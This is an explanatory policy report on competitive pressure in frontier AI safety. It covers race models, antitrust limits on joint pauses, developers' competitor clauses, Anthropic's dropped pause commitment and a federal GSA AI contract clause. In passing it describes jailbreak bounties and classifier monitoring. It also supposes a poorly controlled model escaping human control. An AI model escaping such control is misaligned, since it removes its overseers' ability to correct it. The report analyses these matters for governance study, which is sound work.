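# Procurement, insurance, market access and audits as ways to make all AI developers bear the same safety costs

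## What are safety costs, and why does competition make them hard to bear alone?

A safety cost is the money, staff, computing power, time or sales a company gives up to make its product less dangerous. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They bear safety costs much as airlines and drug makers do. Lawmakers usually define frontier developers by their revenue and the computing power they use in training.

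These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. A company that pays for a safeguard when the others do not risks having a later or more expensive product, but if they all pay, their relative positions stay roughly the same. Four instruments can make all of them bear such a cost: safety conditions in government contracts, insurers' terms, requirements for selling in a market, and compulsory outside audits.

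### What developers pay for

Anthropic's published plans give a fair idea of what safety costs. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that hundreds of people have taken part. During 2026 the company also built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

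The filters use computing power too. In the safeguard plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, classifier models check requests and answers in real time. A slower layer of monitoring then checks them again with a model that needs little computing power, and uses a more demanding one only when something seems suspicious. Chips running these checks are not available to train the next model or serve customers. The same plans call for several people to approve access to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), fake weights to bait intruders, outside specialists to attack the company's systems, and staff to sweep the offices for surveillance equipment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

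Some safety costs are lost business. A filter that blocks help with dangerous biology will also block some honest biologists, so Anthropic planned to vet customers who need an exemption. A customer who fails the vetting, or skips it, buys elsewhere or not at all.

Delay is the most visible cost. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training. Outsiders can only guess how much the six weeks will cost. Anthropic's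 revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public. Existing models keep selling during a delay, so the loss is some fraction of that weekly revenue, made up of the extra sales the new model would have brought and any customers who leave in the meantime.

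### Why a careful company fears losing ground

Customers of AI models respond quickly to changes in which model is best. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter, when revenue grew "only" 45% in three months, largely to a period when its models compared less well with those of rivals such as OpenAI. A company that delays a strong model for safety reasons puts itself at a similar disadvantage.

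Investors add to the pressure. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might judge a publicly traded Anthropic slow and too safe even if its caution was right, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. A lead may also compound. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A six-week delay now could then set the company back more than the same delay later.

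What makes this a trap is that nobody in it needs to be reckless. A safety researcher who left OpenAI described the position of a lab that sincerely wants to be responsible: "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to go faster. The remark appears in Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Each company would accept the delay if its rivals did. Each also has reason to doubt that they will. (Economists put this reasoning into formal models, whose results depend on the assumptions.)

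Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues with some justification that competition also produces a "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A reputation for care can also attract customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay. However, a single rise in a share price is weak evidence, and the recruiting story comes from the head of Anthropic and makes the company look good. The mechanism seems most likely to work for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply, whereas a long delay is visible but expensive to copy. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real",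 writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead, and now calls for legislation.

### Competitors' conduct in the companies' own safety rules

Competitive pressure shows up in the safety frameworks that most frontier developers publish. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply when a model has them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of them (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

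| Company and date of framework | What the company wrote | Conditions it attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously; add no meaningful risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
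| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security | None specific to this case |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | None specific to this case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It weighs what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download | None specific to this case |
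| Amazon, February 2025 | It weighs what a model adds to public research and existing tools | None specific to this case |

The first two clauses are the plainest. The last two may involve rivals' models only by implication.

Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a company's own safeguards cost money without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but think the competitor is a bad baseline. They point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety standards because another airline had killed more passengers. The argument also often fails even when judged by marginal risk. The terrorist may not know which model is unguarded, or may get more help from two models than from either alone. Accidents,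 such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users exposed. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

Their larger worry is what happens when every developer has such a clause. The least careful developer then sets the standard, because each of the others may lower its own safeguards towards that level. This could also happen gradually, as small reductions, each defensible alone, add up to a large one that nobody chose. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not stop it.

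### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic at first went furthest in the other direction, so its change of course is the most telling case. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That version mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency". Anthropic added a broader clause about them in October 2024. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

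Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

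Some of Anthropic's promises to delay survived. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it will delay to match them. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that matters most here.

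This does not fully prove that competition drives safety down. A company that wants looser rules for any reason will find it convenient to blame its rivals, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It also kept many costly safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the November delay shows that it will sometimes do so. But a freedom to pause gives outsiders less assurance than a duty to pause, and Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the industry does so together.

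### Why rivals cannot simply agree

An obvious remedy is a deal: everyone promises the same safeguards, or the same pause. Two things stand in the way.

Such promises are hard to check. According to Williams and colleagues, a company must first work out what a rival's model can do, which developers struggle to do even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. The company must then judge the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret and some of which leave no trace in the model's visible behaviour. Anthropic admits in its 2026 policy that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies, and a developer that cannot detect cheating has to assume that some is happening.

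Competition law is the other obstacle, at least in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price fixing, without considering justifications, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it faces little legal risk under Section 1, but it loses ground to competitors that continue. Pausing together would reduce that disadvantage, but Felstead argues that it could look like a cartel restricting output, one of the things the Act exists to prevent.

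An agreement between AI developers may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case probably bars trading competition off against safety.

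Developers can probably lawfully test each other's models, exchange research on safety methods, report incidents to one another and write common technical standards, provided the arrangement does not extend to prices or release dates. Felstead thinks well-drafted projects of this kind could come under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That statute requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. It does not cover agreements to restrict output. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but on models they had already released; the legality of joint work on unreleased models is less certain. The federal agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, though companies can still ask the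 Department of Justice for its view of a specific plan.

By autumn 2026 these questions had become practical. OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The allegation is unproven, but it is the kind of risk a cautious legal department worries about.

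Congress could grant an exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse". Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though they welcomed guidance from the agencies, and one argued that regulating developers in advance would be better. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the White House and six AI companies reached a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

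### Four levers and five tests

A requirement from outside the group of rivals avoids part of this difficulty, because the rivals do not have to agree on anything. To apply to all of them, it must be imposed at a shared layer, a point they must all pass through to do business. Procurement, insurance, market access and audits can create such a requirement.

Procurement conditions limit a government's AI purchases to suppliers that accept its safety terms. Insurance terms make cover cheaper, more expensive or unavailable depending on how carefully a developer works. Market-access requirements bar companies from selling a model in a state until they have met certain duties. An audit mandate requires developers to let an outside body examine them and report what it finds.

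Each lever faces the same five tests:

- Whom does it reach? Coverage is the share of competitors, or of their sales, that a requirement applies to. A rule that misses one strong rival may leave the others nearly as exposed as before.
- How much does it change behaviour? Developers already do some of what a rule might ask, and some of the rest they can meet with paperwork.
- Can anyone check compliance? An outside inspector may get access that a competitor never would, but still has to judge safeguards that their own builders find hard to measure.
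- How does it fare under competition? Buyers want the best model, and insurers and auditors want clients, so those who apply the requirement may be under pressure to relax it.
- How can a company escape it? One way is relocation: moving its legal seat, its training or its product launches out of reach. Business can also pass to suppliers outside the rule without any company moving, which is leakage. Or the company can stay where it is and lobby for a weaker rule.

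## When does a common requirement change what competitors do?

A requirement that covers only part of a market can still change how every company in it behaves, if it covers a large enough share. That share depends on how much a company gains by being careless when its rivals are careful. A small game with invented numbers shows how to calculate it. Published models of AI races cover much of what the game omits, though their results differ on several points.

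### A worked example

In an illustrative example, two firms share sales of 100, and taking care costs a firm 10. If both firms take care, or neither does, each sells 50. If only one takes care, the other has a cheaper or earlier product and sells 70, leaving 30 for the careful firm. Each firm that skips care also causes accidents that cost each of the two firms 10 on average, for example because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

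| What one firm earns | Rival takes care | Rival skips care |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 |
| Firm skips care | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 − 10 = 30 |

A firm that skips care earns 60 instead of 40 if its rival is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if its rival is careless. Both firms therefore skip care and earn 30 each, although they would earn 40 each if both took care.

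Suppose a requirement bars careless firms from a share *s* of their sales, and no other firm gets those sales. Against a careful rival, a firm that skips care earns 70(1 − *s*) − 10. If *s* is above 2/7, or about 29%, that is less than the 40 it would earn by taking care. Against a careless rival, it earns 50(1 − *s*) − 20. If *s* is above 40%, that is less than the 10 it would earn by taking care.

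Below 29%, the requirement costs careless firms money without changing what they do. Above 40%, each firm takes care whatever it expects of its rival. Between the two thresholds, a firm takes care only if it expects its rival to do the same, so a public deadline or one firm's visible early compliance could be enough to get both to take care.

The thresholds rise with the cost of care. If care costs 15 instead of 10, they become 36% and 50%, so a large buyer might get the whole industry to adopt a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one. This example does not establish whether any government buys that much AI. Weak enforcement also raises the share of sales a requirement must cover. A requirement that covers half of all sales but catches only half of the careless firms deters about as well as one that covers 25%, which is too little in this example. A fine on top of the lost sales would lower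 the thresholds.

The effect also depends on which firms the requirement binds and where the barred sales go. If the requirement binds only one of the two firms, the other skips care regardless. Because its rival is careless, the bound firm takes care only above 40%, and when it does, it earns 10 while its rival earns 60. If the barred sales go to a careful rival instead of to no one, taking care wins customers, so the 40% threshold falls to about 17%, while the 29% threshold doesn't change. If the barred sales go to a careless supplier outside the requirement, the accidents continue.

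In the game, a firm takes care with either everything it sells or nothing. This is realistic for safeguards trained into a model, since the same model serves every customer, but less so for a filter that the firm can switch off for some customers. The game also leaves out degrees of care, the passage of time, harm to anyone but the two firms, and any catastrophe large enough to end the competition.

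### When rivals need a rule at all

Some races need no rule, at least from the competitors' point of view. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers that choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work. An unsafe developer moves *v* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. When a large prize is close, two thresholds follow:

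- As a group, developers do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast but keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*, so haste is worth it only if *v*(1 − *p*) is more than 1.
- Left alone, they settle on safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). A safe developer wins half the time against another safe one and never against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and wins half the time against its own kind, so on average recklessness wins three times as often.

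If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Developers are careful without a rule above 78%, and a rule would only slow them down below 33%. Han and colleagues think regulation helps between the two, where developers choose unsafe work although they would all do better with safe work. When the prize is far off, developers can instead choose safe work although they would all do better with unsafe work, and encouraging risk is then the better policy in the model.

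These conclusions depend on Han and colleagues measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also spread the setback among all the racers, and the two thresholds stayed the same. But their measure leaves out bystanders, and a 20% risk to bystanders is a good reason for a rule even if every developer would rather take that risk.

Developers can also watch each other and respond, which Han and colleagues allow only in a simple form. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centres its model on these responses. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers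 them at rate β.

The outcome depends on the disaster risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh condense into a single "effective hazard". When this hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and racing regardless of the rival is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, racing and restraint are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, as between 29% and 40% in the worked example, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down. A requirement could help there if it gave each firm reason to expect the other to hold back. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and so makes restraint easier. As in Han and colleagues' work, the firms count only their own losses, so racing at low risk may suit them and still be bad for everyone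 else.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people react more to their rivals than to the danger itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a game where unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps a round instead of one and paid more, but carried a personal risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned tests found no effects, as players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that result was less stable. The players were not companies, and exploratory findings often fail to replicate.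 If this one holds, assuring a company that its rivals are careful may do more to discourage unsafe development than raising the company's own risk.

### Whose carelessness matters

The worked example treats the two firms alike. In a real market, regulators have to decide which developers to cover, and the models lead to different choices because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

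*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner matters. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners, and *e* is "enmity", how much a team minds another's success. With μ = 1, two teams and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. A minimum safety level for all teams would also reduce the risk, and it wouldn't change who wins, because it would take the same amount off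 every score.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes instead that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins. A more careful developer gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits to match. All the developers end up equally lax, and how lax depends only on the one that values winning most. The outcome in which nobody takes any care is always stable. A requirement that binds everyone except the developer that values winning most may therefore achieve very little.

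Laws that apply only to frontier developers fit the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, since they cover the companies most likely to win. Such laws leave a dangerous gap under Polborn's assumption if a smaller or foreign developer can build a nearly as powerful system without safeguards.

A third possibility is that every developer adds to the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each put half of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety research. Gan assumes this carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. If the same limit binds all three, the risk falls to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule does. The 75% comes from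 another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than the risk levels themselves. The comparison supports Anthropic's case against pausing alone, although the 18-percentage-point reduction from one lab's restraint is still large.

The models also differ on whether openness makes developers safer, which matters for audits that publish their findings. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new AI models for longer before deploying them. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can use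 the information only to race harder, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival abandon restraint and respond. Frontier developers release AI models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game seems closer to their situation.

### Requiring safety or limiting speed

Developers can keep racing even when a requirement holds them all to the same safety effort. In Gan's model, raising each lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which keeps the risk from falling further. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

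This probably overstates the problem. In Gan's model, serving customers earns the labs nothing, so extra research costs them no revenue. When they put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, they have none left for customers, and no company that depends on sales could operate like that. Some offset is still likely, because a safeguard that makes each step safer also makes it more attractive to take the next step quickly. A requirement that takes time, such as a test that every developer must pass before release, would also partly limit speed.

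Limiting resources works differently and can backfire. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. They found that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level each expects to lose by achieving it and races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it just as hard if it stayed out.

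Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is above the critical number, but less likely if it is below, presumably because firms that expect to gain from AGI then use some of the resources to protect that gain. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are only a few developers, as is roughly the case at the frontier today.

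This is consistent with Gan's case for a limit, because Gan's limit applies to the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider limiting the total, which leaves less for safety as well. The practical lesson is to restrict how developers use their resources before restricting how much they have. Restrictions on use are harder to check, because an inspector can count chips more easily than find out what they are computing.

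The two studies differ more on what happens when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Many companies sell products built on someone else's model, so a requirement can bind the developer, the company that adapts the model, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe.

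In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the adapter can make the final product less safe. For illustration, each unit of safety in the product brings in revenue of 4, which the developer and the adapter share equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a standard, each company adds one unit, so the product's safety level is 2. If a regulator then requires the adapter's product to reach at least 1.8, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the adapter must supply the whole 1.8 to sell anything and still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. A standard of 2.2 would have raised safety. A suitable standard for both companies would also have raised it, and Laufer and colleagues find that this can leave both of them better off.

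Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. A minimum standard for either the developer or the firms raises total safety investment or leaves it unchanged. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modeling competition between the firms that adapt the developer's model. Tsoy's firms aim for a certain total level of safety and fill whatever gap the developer leaves, with or without a standard. In the simple version of Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated adapter adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. A standard makes the adapter fill the gap, which gives the developer a new reason to do less. Real adapters vary, so regulating only adapters risks backfiring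 in a way that regulating developers as well would avoid.

Tsoy also finds that competition can improve safety. The travel agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between agencies. If two firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in costs is worth a third more to the firm that makes it than to the industry. But the developer may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its customers gain.

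This looks like the reverse of the worked example because the two differ in who pays for accidents. In Tsoy's model, a careless firm pays for its own accidents, whereas in the worked example a firm that skips care loses only 10 itself. If it lost more than 30, it would take care without any requirement, whatever its rival did. Tsoy's result therefore fits mistakes that customers notice and blame on the seller, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which no company could pay for, and assumes that regulators enforce their standards perfectly.

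### Whether more competitors make things worse

The sharpest disagreement is about the number of competitors.

| Model | Where the danger comes from | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's lack of care | Usually more risk: 50% with two teams and 80% with five, if μ = 1, enmity is full and nobody knows anyone's capability |
| Han and colleagues | Setbacks to unsafe developers | A rule helps over a wider range of risks |
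| Polborn | The least careful developer | Less recklessness, if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources moving from safety to speed | More risk |
| Gan | The combined hazard of all labs | More risk: 53% with two labs, 75% with three, 81% with four |
| Tsoy | Ordinary accidents that cost the firm itself | Less safety investment in small markets, more in large ones |

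*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams generally mean more risk, but they can mean less if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Two of the conflicting studies share an author, Polborn. In the earlier one, a newcomer that is no more careless than the rest adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the least careful developer. A newcomer also makes cutting corners less rewarding, since a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many developers. The incentive to cut corners is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* developers, which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. This holds when winning is worth little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth more than that loss, three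 developers are more reckless than two under the same equations.

In the later study, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and more of it goes into speed when it is divided among more firms. Which result applies depends on whether danger comes from the worst product or from the pace of the whole industry. AI plausibly involves both, because one badly guarded model is enough to help a terrorist, and a fast industry leaves less time for safety research. Regulators can impose a common limit without settling this question, since a limit that binds every developer lowers the risk in either case. They would need to settle it before approving a merger or funding a new competitor on the ground that doing so makes AI safer.

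## What can government buyers demand through their contracts?

A government can set safety conditions for the AI it buys without passing a new law. The conditions apply to every company that wants the contract, wherever it is based. The main American example is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but it demands little that would make a model safer. Governments seem to buy too little from frontier developers to impose anything expensive on them. A government can also use its buying power against a developer's own limits, as a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic showed in 2026.

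### How a contract condition works

Companies must qualify before they can sell to the government. Many agencies buy through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA can add a clause to all these contracts in one update. The first draft of its AI clause gave suppliers 60 days to accept it or lose their place in the catalogue, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*.

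The prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, often did not train the model. It may be a consultancy that builds a tool on a model from OpenAI or Google. The clause therefore has a flow-down term, which requires the prime contractor to put the same duties into its contracts with certain subcontractors. The prime contractor must also vet them and report a material violation within 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

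Enforcement depends on inspection and penalties. The government can test the product, stop using it, or terminate the contract "for cause", meaning the contractor is at fault and may owe money. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while in breach may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act if the breach is material to payment. Baker Botts notes that the White House's budget office has already declared compliance with these AI terms material.

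### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published a first draft of the clause in March 2026, a revised draft in June and the final text at the end of September. It issued the final text as a "deviation" from its regulations, which lets officials use the clause before GSA completes a formal rulemaking. They can also add it to existing contracts.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the full text of the first draft. The lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compared it with the June draft in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the reporter Will (2026) described the version now in force.

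| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | Purchases of language models and tools built on them, including document software |
| Changes that weaken safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying them | Same | Same |
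| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs, without a cap | Official sets a cap for each contract | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow a list of principles | Supplier must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
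| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Contractor must favour models under US control | Prime contractors need not pass foreign-control terms on to fully open models |

The final clause no longer covers a consultancy whose staff use a chatbot internally, as long as the government neither receives nor uses the tool. But it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft exempted language models inside ordinary office software.

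### Which terms concern safety

Most of the clause protects data. Under the June draft, the government owns what its staff type into a model and what the model produces. Suppliers may not train models on this data and must set up their systems so that their own employees cannot read it. These terms matter to an agency handling tax records or medical files, but they would not prevent a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

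The neutrality terms stem from a July 2025 executive order against "ideological biases" in models the government buys (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA removed most of this language from the final version but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use that phrase to reject suppliers whose models give answers they dislike (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026).

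The clause addresses open models mainly in its terms on foreign control. It defines a fully open model as one whose design, weights, code and training data anyone can inspect, and an open-weight model as one released with its weights but without the code and data behind them. The clause exempts fully open models and other open-source components from the foreign-control terms that a prime contractor must pass on, but it does not exempt open-weight models. The distinction makes sense if the worry is a flaw that a foreign government planted during training, since inspectors can look for one more easily when they have the data. It has little to do with misuse, because anyone who downloads either kind of model can try to remove its safeguards.

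The safety terms proper are the seven-day notice, the right to test and the right to suspend.

A supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model's guardrails weaker, its answers less truthful or its output more biased. The changed model may already be in use when the notice arrives. The duty also compares a model only with its own earlier versions, so a developer that removes a filter against hacking requests must report it, while a rival that never had such a filter has nothing to report. This condition therefore does not bar the careless firm in the two-firm example from any sales.

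The right to test is potentially stronger. GSA's first draft let the government run automated tests at any time with its own benchmarks, and keep the benchmarks secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. However, the tests covered the system as the supplier had configured it for government users, so they could miss weaker safeguards in the version on sale to everyone else, or in a model that the developer uses only internally. The draft also set no score that a model had to reach. (Some proposals would go further and make outside audits a condition of the contract.)

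The June version let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The final version lets it suspend a model whenever it likes, so an official who sees worrying test results does not have to prove a breach first. But the official must be willing to do without the model, which gets harder as an agency builds its work around it.

The 25% cap limits what a supplier pays to remove a system after a termination for cause. On a $4 million order, the supplier would pay at most $1 million on top of losing the work. The cap weakens the condition, but this matters less for safety than it might seem, because both drafts imposed these costs only for breaches of the neutrality principles. GSA's most specific financial penalty was for political bias, and it set no financial penalty for weak safeguards.

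### What industry got changed

Suppliers won substantial concessions between March and October. By June, GSA had agreed to give them a written warning and a chance to fix problems before they became liable for removal costs, and had confirmed that they need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It had also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of these changes and asked for more time and lighter duties.

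The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The chipmaker Nvidia complained instead that the rule would place duties on publishers of open models who might never see any government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a sellers' association, made an argument similar to Palantir's: a company that only integrates a model cannot guarantee how its developer built it (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

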